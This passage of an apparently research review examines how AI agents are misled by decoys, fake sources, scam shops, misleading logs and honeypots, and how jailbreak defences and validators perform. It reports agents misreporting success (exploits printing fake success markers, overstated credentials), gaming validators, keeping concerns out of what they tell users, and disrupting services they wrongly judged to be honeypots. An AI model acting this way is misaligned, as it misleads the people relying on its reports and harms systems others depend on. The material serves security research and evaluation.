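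Soosahabi and Namsani reply that the same detections trigger misdirection and blocking, so misdirection affects no more honest users than a refusal would. The number of false alarms is the same, but each one may do more harm when the user gets a fake answer instead of a refusal. Attacks are also rare, so most of the fake answers can go to honest users. In a hypothetical example, one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, so about 91% of the fake answers go to honest users.

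Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct doesn't make a chatbot less useful because it acts only after the chatbot has refused. In their tests, two chatbots scored the same with and without it on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions about things like length and format. But chatbots rarely refuse such instructions. They are most likely to refuse by mistake when people ask harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and IFEval provides little evidence of how ProAct affects those people.

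Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they did not study the effect on honest users. They think misdirection may suit systems in which agents deal with other agents, and that a chatbot may still need clear refusals to warn people or explain its policies. They suggest a separate module that chooses between refusal and misdirection based on the detector's confidence and the apparent severity of the threat. A high threshold for misdirection would mislead fewer honest users, but it would also give cautious attackers refusals they can learn from.

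### What happens to authorised testers?

Companies and outside researchers use the same attacks and the same judges to find a chatbot's weaknesses before criminals do. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that almost every paper on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate assigned by an automated judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) adds that the rate means something different when the judge, the target model, the set of requests or the test procedure changes. A defence aimed at the judge makes these rates even harder to compare, because the judge's error then depends on the system being tested.

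Going by the CMPE results, a tester who ran ordinary PAIR against Vicuna and trusted its reports would count 8 jailbreaks in 50 attempts when the chatbot used refusals and 43 in 50 when it used misdirection. The tester would conclude that misdirection had made the chatbot about five times easier to break, when the real successes had fallen from five to none. If the company then trained its next model on the reported jailbreaks, it would be correcting failures that never happened.

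The tester may also miss real flaws because the search ends early. PAIR stopped after an average of 20 rounds against CMPE on Vicuna, compared with 45 when the defence refused. A search that stops at round 20 misses a prompt that would have worked in round 30, which a more careful attacker can still find. The final report can therefore omit real flaws, as in the experiments that hid successful attacks on a web shop, but here it can also include invented ones.

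Soosahabi and Namsani don't discuss authorised testers, but their procedure suggests a remedy. They were able to sort the claimed jailbreaks because they knew which responses CMPE had written. A company could keep the same record and give it to its testers, or switch the misdirection off for their accounts so that they test the underlying chatbot. Both options require the company's cooperation, so an independent researcher who buys access like any other customer would have to check every claimed jailbreak by hand or by some method the company can't influence.

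The company could not switch off the fake answers in the models that Pandey and colleagues trained, or look them up in a record, because the preference for useless answers is part of the model. A tester should then report a nonsensical answer as a real success if the goal was to get past the model's refusal, since it reveals a weakness the company may want to repair, but as a false success if the goal was to obtain usable instructions.

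## Where else are agents shown results that are not real?

An agent that attacks a server or a chatbot can try something and watch how the target reacts. Agents in other jobs often rely on weaker evidence that they have finished. A research agent stops when it has found sources that support an answer, an office agent stops when it has recorded a decision that fits the files and logs it read, and a shopping agent stops when the site accepts its payment. An opponent who writes the sources, the logs or the shop's pages can meet these conditions.

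### False sources in search results

Zhan and colleagues, who described the grounding paradox, built a test program called Potemkin that sits between an agent and its tools and alters some of the tools' responses. In one set of experiments, agents judged whether 150 claims from a fact-checking collection were true. Each search returned ten passages, including one, three or five false ones that Potemkin had added. Agents could decline to answer, so the error rates cover only the verdicts they gave.

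Five models released in 2024 gave the wrong verdict an average of 8% of the time when all the passages were genuine. The average rose to 40% with one false passage, 56% with three and 58% with five. An opponent therefore doesn't need to control most of the search results, because one false passage caused more than half of the increase seen with five. With five false passages, the error rate ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Qwen2.5-72B, though API errors left Qwen2.5 with fewer runs than the others.

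Zhan and colleagues found that false passages in the plain style of a news agency misled agents more often (55%) than formal ones with citations and statistics (42%) or rumours (37%). Agents also rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident ("results prove"). However, the percentages imply only about ten wrong verdicts for cautious wording and five for confident wording, so this difference could easily be chance.

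Newer models did better but still made many errors. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with half the passages false, the error rate averaged 42.5% across five models, ranging from 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They don't report these models' error rates on genuine passages, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the false ones.

A model tested on real claims may also remember the answers from its training. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided this by generating four small internets with 15,476 articles about invented organisations and events. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. In half of the runs, the first search returned one false article as the top result, and everything else stayed the same. With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, and the accuracy of o3, an earlier OpenAI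 model, fell from 48% to 17%.

The agents could have found the truth, because several independent articles supported it and each agent was allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use. But GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool got 98% of the questions right without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the four internets. Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in first place, so they can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content.

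These failures differ from those on a decoy server, where the agent has nothing else to read. Shah and Ozgur's agents could consult sources that the opponent did not control, but either did not look for them or did not use them well. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of new regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

An opponent can also make one source look like many. *EchoSpec* (2026) cites earlier work in which research agents treated paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources. Its own test adds paraphrased copies of a false claim to some searches and copies of the true claim to others. The copies contain no new evidence, so an agent that changes its answer because of them is responding to repetition.

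The only account of a similar test on the newest models is second-hand. Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, an unsigned summary of one developer's benchmark, reports that nine models with publicly available weights easily spotted isolated lies. Their average accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when several fake pages repeating the same falsehood surrounded one real source. Two of the models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8, were never misled by the fake pages. If these results hold up, a single false article like the one that misled GPT-5 may no longer mislead the best current models, but several pages repeating the same falsehood can still mislead most of them.

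### Fake papers and decoy pages for crawlers

In Potemkin's other experiments, agents wrote literature reviews on topics such as the most influential papers about Adam, a method for training neural networks. An agent met its success criterion when it found enough relevant, well-cited papers. It could make up to ten calls to search for papers, open them and list their references. Zhan and colleagues used a fixed copy of nearly 10,000 real papers and their citations, and added fake papers that cite one another in a loop.

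Qwen2.5 opened at least one fake paper in 96% of runs, GPT-4o in 95%, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Llama 3 did so in only 6%, mostly because it hardly used its tools. It both opened a paper and followed references in just 8 of its 450 runs, and it opened a fake paper in 7 of those. Agents often failed to reject even crude fakes. For example, GPT-4o opened papers from made-up journals and conferences in 52% of runs.

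Zhan and colleagues call this "policy collapse", but agents kept returning to the fake papers in less than 1% of runs. An agent counted as entering the trap if it opened even one fake paper. The main harm was wasted effort. In runs where they entered the trap, the four models that regularly used their tools spent 45% to 73% of their retrieval calls on fake papers.

The fakes could also end up in the finished review. Qwen2.5 listed an invented survey as a key paper, with a conference, a year and 450 citations, and rated its confidence as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in one review that it could not find the original Adam paper, and it relied partly on information from its training.

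Among the five newer models, the share of runs that entered the trap ranged from 51% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Qwen3.5. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting these traps are separate abilities, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Their newer results give this only limited support, because the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also entered the fewest traps. Five models are too few to show whether the two abilities are related.

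Website owners use a similar maze against crawlers, programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced one called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it adds links that human visitors don't see. These lead to AI-generated pages, which link to more AI-generated pages.

A crawler typically measures its progress by the number of pages it has collected, and every decoy page adds to that number. Blocking the crawler would alert its operator, just as a refusal alerts someone attacking a chatbot. Most crawlers follow links without evaluating the pages, so the decoys don't have to be convincing until a person or program examines the collection. Cloudflare designed the pages to contain accurate facts unrelated to the site, so the crawler's operator wastes time and storage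 but doesn't necessarily end up with false information. Like other decoys, the maze also helps identify the visitors who enter it.

### Files, logs and command output

Agents that maintain software and computer systems rely on notes, status reports and the output of commands. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tests what happens when one of these is wrong. Its benchmark, EnvTrustBench, has 11 scenarios based on routine operations work. The agent has to write a decision to a file, and by its own criterion it is finished once the file contains a decision that the evidence supports.

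In one scenario, the agent has to repair a failed software build. The project's files show that the correct setting is "stable", but a diagnostic script prints that this setting has failed and recommends an old workaround. In other scenarios, the agent chooses which ledger to use for a billing check, or decides whether to replace a password or allow a database change. Each scenario includes a misleading claim and at least one way for the agent to discover that the claim is wrong.

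The main measure is the share of runs that end in the wrong decision that the misleading evidence suggests. A program checks the decision file and the record of the run, so the agent's own account does not affect the score. Sheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and five scaffolds (programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools), with 275 runs each. The agents made the wrong decision in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%.

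| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 89% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 86% | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 67% | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72% | – | – | 84% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96% | – | – | 96% | 94% |

The scaffold made a clear difference for Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 and almost none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it ran only in Claude Code, so part of its advantage may come from the scaffold.

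Its average also combines very different results across scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the wrong decision in the 25 runs of the database scenario. In one of those cases, a downloaded script contained a claim that the change was approved, and running the script would have overwritten the agent's decision file. The agent read the script without running it, worked out what it would do, and checked the current approval records before deciding. But the same model and scaffold made the wrong decision in all 25 runs of the billing scenario and all 25 runs of a scenario about choosing a login component. Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex made the wrong decision in only two runs of the login scenario. An agent that checks its evidence carefully in one task may therefore not do so in another.

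Sheng and colleagues also inspected the four scaffolds whose code is public. All four could block a risky command or ask for permission to run it, but none required the agent to confirm its evidence first. Permission checks would not have prevented most of these errors, because the wrong decision was usually an ordinary line in a file the agent was supposed to write.

The 83% is not an estimate of how often agents fail at work. Sheng and colleagues wrote five cases for each scenario and used the results of each to design the next, which may have made the later cases harder. They also expected agents to decide correctly without the misleading claim, but report no matching runs to show how often they would have.

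### Outdated evidence and planted evidence

EnvTrustBench mixes evidence that an opponent might plant with evidence that is just out of date. One case contains an old note that a previous export route worked when the new one failed. Such notes build up in any company without anyone meaning to deceive. The downloaded script in the database case looks more like an attack, since it carries a false claim of authority and changes the agent's work. The EnvTrustBench project page lists outdated records separately from planted observations, false output from running programs, misleading memories and executable files. The published rates combine all five, so we don't know whether agents handle honest mistakes better than deliberate deception.

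An agent that reads a single false note can't tell whether the note is outdated or an opponent falsified it, but the two cases call for different checks. An outdated note usually conflicts with newer records, so comparing dates may be enough to expose it. An opponent can defeat that check by putting a recent date on a false record or by falsifying the second record too. An opponent who learns which record the agent consults can also target that one next, whereas accidental errors don't change in response to the agent's checks.

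In the benchmark, the opponent cannot tamper with the agent's own workspace or tools, and the agent always has some way to find the truth. The results therefore measure how often agents failed to use a check that would have worked. The same agents could only do worse against an opponent who controls every record.

### Fake shops

A shopping agent usually treats an accepted payment or an order confirmation as the end of its task, even though its user wants the goods. *Scamlexity*, published in 2025 by Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, describes an early test of this mismatch. The researchers used an AI tool to create a fake Walmart shop and opened it in Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. They told the agent, "Buy me an Apple Watch."

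Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet completed the purchase and handed over the payment details despite an odd logo and web address. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* adds that the fake shop did not fool Comet every time. The demonstration shows that an agent can buy from a fake shop, but it covers one product on one site, and Guardio has a commercial interest in the result.

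Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, independent test in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 scam websites, most of which victims or authorities had reported, and 53 legitimate ones. They then asked agents to do ordinary tasks on these sites, such as buying an item or booking a rental. The sites ran on the researchers' own computers, so no money changed hands. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step the scammer wanted, such as making a payment or submitting a password. The table shows how often agents were deceived across all the scam sites and in two categories of fraud.

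| Model | All scam sites | Sellers that never deliver | Fee to withdraw a fake gain | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 8% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 21% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 26% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 38% | 100% |

The second category resembles the decoys that defenders build. The site shows the user a profit that does not exist and demands a further payment to release it, which the user also loses. On five sites, the main sign of fraud was a related trick, a fake parcel-tracking page offered as proof that a parcel existed. No model paid on any of these sites, but five are too few to show that agents reliably recognize such proof as fake.

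The most deceptive scam sites looked like ordinary businesses, such as shops, with their own plausible web address and a request for a normal payment. The most deceptive fifth of the sites accounted for two thirds of all the deceptions, while about half of the sites (186) deceived none of the six models. Agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They completed the final step in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for a password, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

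Agents seldom investigated before they paid. In the 492 deceptions, the agent typically took two more actions after the main warning sign appeared, and it then opened a page with reviews, terms, contact details or company information in only 13 cases. In 220 of the deceptions, the agent mentioned a specific risk before it took the final step. One agent questioned a deposit that had to go to a private person but still paid it, even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents that proceeded after raising a concern most often cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

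Every scam site in the test showed at least one warning sign before the agent could pay. Wu and colleagues had to add the sign themselves on about half of the sites, partly because some real scams become apparent only after payment. A shop that takes the money and sends nothing may give no warning beforehand, so agents could fall for such shops more often on the open web than they fell for the scams in the test. The test could also overstate the risk, because each agent started on the scam site, whereas a real buyer's agent might have chosen another shop.

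The agent's report to its user also matters, because the user could still cancel the payment. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare the agents' claims about completed actions with each site's log. At most 1% of each model's runs on scam sites failed because the agent reported an action it had not taken. But Wu and colleagues do not report how often a deceived agent told its user that the order had gone through. The log could not expose such a report as false, because it would show that the agent had paid even though the shop never intended to send anything. The agents' messages might not warn the user either. In 164 of 220 deceptions where the agent had a concern near the end, the concern appeared in its reasoning but not in the text it wrote alongside its actions.

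### Which of these are false successes?

In nearly all of these cases, the agent met its criterion without reaching the goal. The false evidence may be about the result of the agent's action, as when a shop confirms an order it will never send, or about a fact the agent uses to choose its next step, as when an old note gives the wrong export route. In the second kind of case, the action works as the agent intended, but the agent chose the wrong one.

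| Case | Criterion that the agent met | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seller that never delivers | The shop accepted the payment | False success |
| Crawler in a maze of decoy pages | The number of pages grew | False success if the operator wanted useful text |
| Fake papers in a finished review | The review lists relevant papers | False success |
| Fake papers opened but not used | None | Wasted effort |
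| False article or passage in search results | A source supports the answer | False belief about the subject |
| Misleading note, log or status report | The decision file is complete | False belief about what to do |
| Unfair terms that the site displays | The booking or purchase went through | Neither, if the agent read the terms and accepted them |

Some cases in EnvTrustBench are hard to classify. When a diagnostic script falsely reports that the correct repair has failed, the case resembles concealed success. The agent may then choose the workaround and report the job as done. Sheng and colleagues count only the final decision, so their figures can't distinguish this error from simply trusting an old note.

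False beliefs are often easier to prevent, because the agent can compare sources before it acts, and one search may be enough to find the truth. An agent buying from a shop that never delivers can check the seller's history first, but the decisive evidence does not exist until the goods fail to arrive, perhaps weeks after the agent reported success.

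## Does warning an agent about deception help, and what does suspicion cost?

Chen et al. and Roh et al. told their agents to be sceptical of what they found, but the agents still made mistakes. Neither team ran unwarned agents for comparison, so we can't tell how much the warnings helped. Golinelli et al. gave their agents no warning. On sites with traps, these agents typically needed about 20 more turns even when they found the flag, and we don't know whether a warning would have changed that.

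Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, compared matched agents with and without a warning. The warned agents recognised far more honeypots, but their prompt also explained how to spot a honeypot.

### A warning that came with instructions

Rouxii is a penetration-testing program. A language model chooses from a fixed set of probes, the program runs them, and the model labels each service on the target machine as real, a honeypot or absent. Cordeiro and colleagues ran two versions with the same models, probes and targets. The warned version's prompt listed known signs of honeypots and gave a rule for classifying services, and the program flagged any of these signs in the probe results. In the unwarned version, the model received only the raw results.

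Cordeiro and colleagues tested three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on eleven network setups. Each setup could include a genuine or honeypot server for SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely. It could also include two honeypots, one imitating an industrial controller and the other a fuel tank gauge. The researchers repeated everything twelve times and collected 1,544 reports, 792 from the two versions of Rouxii and the rest from two other agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy.

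The unwarned version identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services (19%), and the warned version identified 979 (97%). In every repetition, the unwarned version identified at most 24% and the warned version at least 94%. The warned version also raised fewer false alarms, calling the genuine SSH server a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts (0.7%), compared with 7 of 142 (4.9%) for the unwarned version.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the unwarned agents had the evidence but did not interpret it as deception. The logs contain at least one relevant sign in more than 99% of cases for both the warned and unwarned agents, so the two groups saw nearly the same signals.

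However, the warned prompt included both an instruction to look for honeypots and a description of what they look like. The unwarned agents already knew that honeypots were possible, since "honeypot" was one of the labels they could choose. They recognised 98 of 144 fake servers that used the familiar SSH protocol, but none of 216 fake services that used Modbus, a protocol for industrial controllers. A general lack of suspicion would have lowered both scores, so missing knowledge seems the better explanation. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe the models' trouble with niche protocols as a knowledge gap. A third group of agents, given a general warning but no list of signs, would have separated the two effects.

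*Say Shibboleth* attributes Rouxii's result to a prompt with specific clues for detecting honeypots, and those clues covered the same three open-source honeypots that the agents faced. Such clues would still be useful on the internet, where many operators neglect their honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months. But a list of known signs would probably help much less against unfamiliar decoys, such as AgentSnare, which invents its contents during the attack, or an isolated copy that runs the same software as the real application.

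The Honeyval experiments come closer to testing a general warning, because those agents knew they might face honeypots but received no list of signs. In the one comparison with real applications, the agent flagged honeypots only slightly more often than it flagged the real applications.

### How much does an agent's suspicion tell us?

SSH was the only service in the Rouxii experiment with both a genuine and a fake version, so we can compare correct suspicions with false ones only for SSH. The table counts a run without a verdict as not suspicious. The last column is a calculation for a hypothetical network where one server in ten is a decoy and the agent drops every server it suspects.

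| Agent | Fake servers it suspected | Genuine servers it suspected | Share of dropped servers that would be genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouxii, warned | 141 of 144 | 1 of 144 | 6% |
| Rouxii, unwarned | 98 of 144 | 7 of 144 | 39% |
| HackingBuddy | 31 of 198 | 35 of 198 | 91% |
| PentestGPT | 8 of 144 | 19 of 144 | 96% |

HackingBuddy suspected genuine servers about as often as fake ones, so dropping servers at random would have worked about as well. PentestGPT did worse, suspecting the genuine server more than twice as often as the fake one. These results show that an agent can give reasons for calling a server a decoy even when its verdict carries no information. They don't show that the two agents are worse designs than Rouxii, because they work differently and often failed to finish.

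Even the warned version's low false-alarm rate is uncertain. All 142 verdicts concerned copies of the same genuine server, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would treat other real systems. With only one false alarm, the true rate for this server could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, about a quarter of the dropped servers in the imagined network would be genuine.

The warning helped most with industrial equipment, but the test could not measure false alarms there. Cordeiro and colleagues had no genuine industrial devices, so every industrial service in the test was a honeypot. An agent that labeled all of them honeypots would have scored 100%. The researchers also cite a census of about 150,000 industrial systems on the internet, which estimated that about one in five were honeypots or otherwise anomalous. The same agent would misclassify about four in five of those systems.

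### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

An agent that recognises a decoy may still act on it. Prinos, Brush and Denton studied how often this happens. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), an executive briefing from their employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises the results. The researchers gave 21 models a 174-item questionnaire that an earlier study had used with 47 people. Each item showed something an attacker might find while surveying a target, such as a list of files or a web server's responses. Some lines were harmless, some pointed to real weaknesses and some were traps. The models marked what they would attack.

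The models fell for 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for the people. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Models that named traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised traps in 10% and attacked 68%.

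Part of the gap between models and people may exist because the models were willing to mark more. They also found more of the real weaknesses (77.6%, compared with 44% for the people), so they marked roughly twice as many real weaknesses and traps. The people were slightly more selective, but not by the factor of two that the trap figures alone suggest.

The 73.4% is also hard to interpret. In one published example, a model recognised two lines as decoys and then attacked a different line, which was also a trap. If the study counted such cases, the figure includes models that recognised one trap and missed another. Another model wrote that an old server might be a honeypot but was worth probing anyway. That choice is reasonable in a questionnaire, where an attacker has no budget to protect and no reason to fear detection.

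An agent can also attack a trap without believing what it returns. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked most of the traps in the questionnaire but never submitted a planted secret in the live attacks that Roh and colleagues ran. Its instructions in the live attacks probably helped, since they asked it to verify shortcuts and note any decoys it saw. ARTEX sometimes reported one planted value as genuine while calling another item a decoy, which was closer to how the questionnaire's models behaved.

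Cordeiro and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when they questioned the Rouxii agents after each run. The unwarned version also listed as vulnerable 66% of the services it called honeypots, and the warned version did so for 58% of its own. A tester who copied the list of vulnerable services into a report would include many findings that the agent had already identified as fake. Recognising a decoy therefore prevents a false report only if the agent's instructions or program make it remove the suspected finding or at least mark it as doubtful.

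### How a warning affects people

In the Tularosa study, which Cordeiro and colleagues summarise, 130 professional penetration testers attacked networks under four conditions that varied whether decoys were present and what the testers knew about them. Testers warned of possible deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys.

This is nearly the reverse of the Rouxii result, but the two warnings were different. The people learned only that deception was possible, which gave them reason to doubt everything but no way to settle the doubt. The warned Rouxii agents also learned what to look for. A defender could therefore gain by telling attackers that a network contains decoys, as long as the attackers can't check which machines are fake.

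Agents may also become more cautious. After each run, Cordeiro and colleagues asked the agents for their next step, first without mentioning deception and then after telling them that some of the services were honeypots. Once told, the unwarned version said it would avoid 23% of the targets it had planned to attack, and the warned version said it would avoid 40%. Both figures combine genuine and fake services, so we don't know how many real targets the agents gave up. These are also the agents' stated plans, whereas the Tularosa study observed people during an attack.

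### Suspicion as a spending decision

An agent can act without first deciding whether a machine is fake. Xie and colleagues treat suspicion as one of several reasons to spend less on a target. They gave an attacking agent 20 machines: 8 honeypots and 12 genuine machines with known weaknesses. The agent ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and could spend between $1 and $5 on model calls in each run.

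Before the agent tried to break in, a separate program screened for honeypots by comparing each machine's behaviour with that of known honeypots and genuine servers. It rejected a machine only when two different probes pointed to a honeypot. This removed 4 of the 8 honeypots and none of the genuine machines. A simpler check, based on the identifying information each server sent, caught 3 honeypots and wrongly rejected one genuine machine.

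The remaining machines received a score, and the agent attacked the one with the highest score:

score = b × V − (1 − b) × P − μ × c

Here *b* ranges from 0 to 1 and rises the more genuine a machine looks, though it is not a true probability. *V* is the severity of the machine's known weakness, also from 0 to 1. *P* is a penalty for entering a honeypot, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.438 because an agent with a simple stopping rule lost an average of about $0.44 per honeypot. The last term makes a machine less attractive as the agent spends money on it. In that term, *c* is the amount already spent on the machine, and μ rises when the agent spends faster than planned.

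Suppose machine A has a severe weakness (V = 0.9) but looks doubtful (b = 0.5), and machine B has a milder weakness (V = 0.6) but looks genuine (b = 0.9). Before the agent has spent anything, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.50, so the agent starts with B. If μ is 10 and the agent spends $0.05 on B without success, B's score falls to about zero and the agent switches to A. Suspicion only delayed the attack on A, so the agent can still find A's weakness if A is genuine.

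If the agent gets in, the program runs another check to see whether the break-in is real, testing whether commands behave consistently and whether the machine can send data to a server the attacker controls. This check cut average spending per honeypot after entry from $0.50 to $0.04.

Xie and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones over three runs at each budget. The table shows the total number of genuine machines confirmed in the three runs. The highest possible total was 12, because the agent could break into only four of the genuine machines.

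| Budget per run | Full method | Equal budget for each machine | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| $4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| $5 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The full method did best at budgets of $3 and above, though a lead of two machines over three runs could easily be chance. Suspicion explains only part of the result, because moving on from unproductive targets mattered more for this agent than knowing whether they were fake. When Xie and colleagues removed the screening before entry at the $5 budget, the total fell only from 11 to 10, although the money lost to honeypots rose from $0.18 to $0.61 per run. Without the check after entry, the total fell to 8. Without the term that penalises money already spent, it fell to 1, because the agent kept working on machines it should have left.

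### Real flaws dismissed as bait

Xie and colleagues tested the check after entry on 16 machines and it made no mistakes, but they had set up the laboratory so that genuine machines could reach the attacker's server and honeypots could not. Many companies block outgoing connections from important machines. On such a network, the check would label a real break-in as fake, and the agent would abandon some of its most valuable findings. A defender could also defeat the check by letting a honeypot send harmless data out.

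How much harm such a mistake does depends on who runs the agent. A criminal with thousands of possible targets loses little by skipping a genuine one, but an authorised tester who dismisses a real flaw leaves the client exposed. Suppose that missing a real flaw is ten times as bad for the client as investigating a false one. The tester should drop a finding only if its chance of being real is below one in eleven, or about 9%. In the imagined network with one decoy in ten, the warned version of Rouxii would meet this standard, since only 6% of the servers it suspected would be genuine. The unwarned version, at 39%, would not. The warned version would also fail if its actual false alarm rate were near 4%, which the data allow.

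A tester can avoid much of this harm by reporting the finding along with the reason for doubting it. The client usually knows which of its machines are decoys and can often settle the question quickly. If an agent silently drops the finding, the client can't check it.

### Real systems taken for simulations

An agent that mistakes a real system for a decoy or a simulation may also act less carefully. It might change or delete things it would leave alone if it thought people depended on them.

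The Rouxii experiment shows how this could happen, because it gave agents the option of disrupting a service they had identified as a honeypot. The warned version chose disruption in 655 of 663 cases, and the unwarned version in 140 of 195. These rates don't measure what the agents would do on their own initiative, since the prompts described an authorised test in a controlled laboratory and told them to follow the instructions. But the agents relied on their own labels, some of which were wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues prevented any harm by having the program act only where a honeypot was actually present. That safeguard would not be available on a network where nobody has a list of the decoys.

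## Can a separate check confirm a claimed success?

An agent's suspicion is a poor guide to which of its successes are real, so a tester may prefer to use a validator, a separate check that tests the evidence for a claim. A claim can be false because the agent misread or invented the evidence, or because the target forged it. A validator that catches the agent's inventions may still accept a forgery if the target controls the evidence that the validator reads.

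### False claims when nobody is deceiving the agent

Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, found that false claims of success can be common even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. They had coding agents write exploits for 20 published flaws in Java projects. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. In one set of runs, an exploit passed if it ran without crashing and printed a success marker. The agent wrote the exploit, so it also controlled when the marker was printed.

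In a second set, the exploit also had to reach a chosen line of the project's code, and monitoring software recorded whether it did. Gezgin and colleagues then checked all 116 passing exploits from both sets against the known location of each flaw, and 51 (44%) never reached the flaw.

The first version of the paper also reports a higher figure from inspection by hand, 71.5% invalid. The base of this percentage is unclear, because the abstract refers to both successful and failed exploits, while the discussion refers only to successful ones. In a later version, Gezgin and colleagues inspected by hand only the exploits that had failed the automated comparison, so the 44% is the better-documented figure. The 44% could be too low, since a program can run the vulnerable code without exploiting it.

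The invalid exploits failed in several ways. One created a test file through the project's normal functions and used the file as proof of a break-in. Another attacked an imitation of the flawed code that the agent had written itself. A third printed a success message even when its check had failed.

The monitoring record seems to have been harder to satisfy by accident than the printed marker. Of the 52 exploits that only had to print the marker, 22 (42%) reached the real flaw, compared with 43 of the 64 (67%) that also had to reach a chosen line. The comparison is imperfect because agents in the second set also received a suspected path through the code as guidance. A language model picked that path, which was sometimes unrelated to the flaw.

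Real attackers have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude often overstated its findings, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

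Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude's claims were false. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes scepticism about a different claim, that AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributes the false claims to the model. But a credential that does not work could also be a honeytoken, and Anthropic does not discuss whether any victims had planted them.

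### Code that tests the agent's evidence

XBOW, a company that builds security-testing agents, does not let them judge their own findings. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt explained that asking a language model whether a flaw is real produces many false positives. Letting the model run commands does not solve the problem. One agent concluded that it had read the target's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read its own machine's password file instead.

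XBOW therefore asks the agent for a specific kind of evidence and tests it with ordinary code. An agent that claims to have found SQL injection has to supply two requests, which it can adapt to the site. One should make the database pause for one second and the other for five. XBOW's code sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time, so the agent can't pass the test by writing a convincing report.

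The kind of evidence XBOW requires affects which errors the validator makes. Suppose an agent claims that it can read any file on a server. The validator could accept a single request that returns the server's password file, but this would let through more false claims. It could instead require a script that returns whichever file the validator specifies, but this would reject more real flaws. A simple decoy with one fake password file would pass the first test and fail the second. A decoy like AgentSnare, which generates files on request and keeps them for later requests, might pass both.

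Agents also found ways to satisfy the validators without finding a flaw. One validator tested whether a site could be made to run an outsider's script in a visitor's browser. It opened the web address the agent submitted and looked for a pop-up message. Dolan-Gavitt had forgotten to make the validator check the type of address, so an agent submitted one that contained the script, and the message appeared without any flaw in the site. In another case, an agent exploited a disabled browser protection to rewrite the browser's history.

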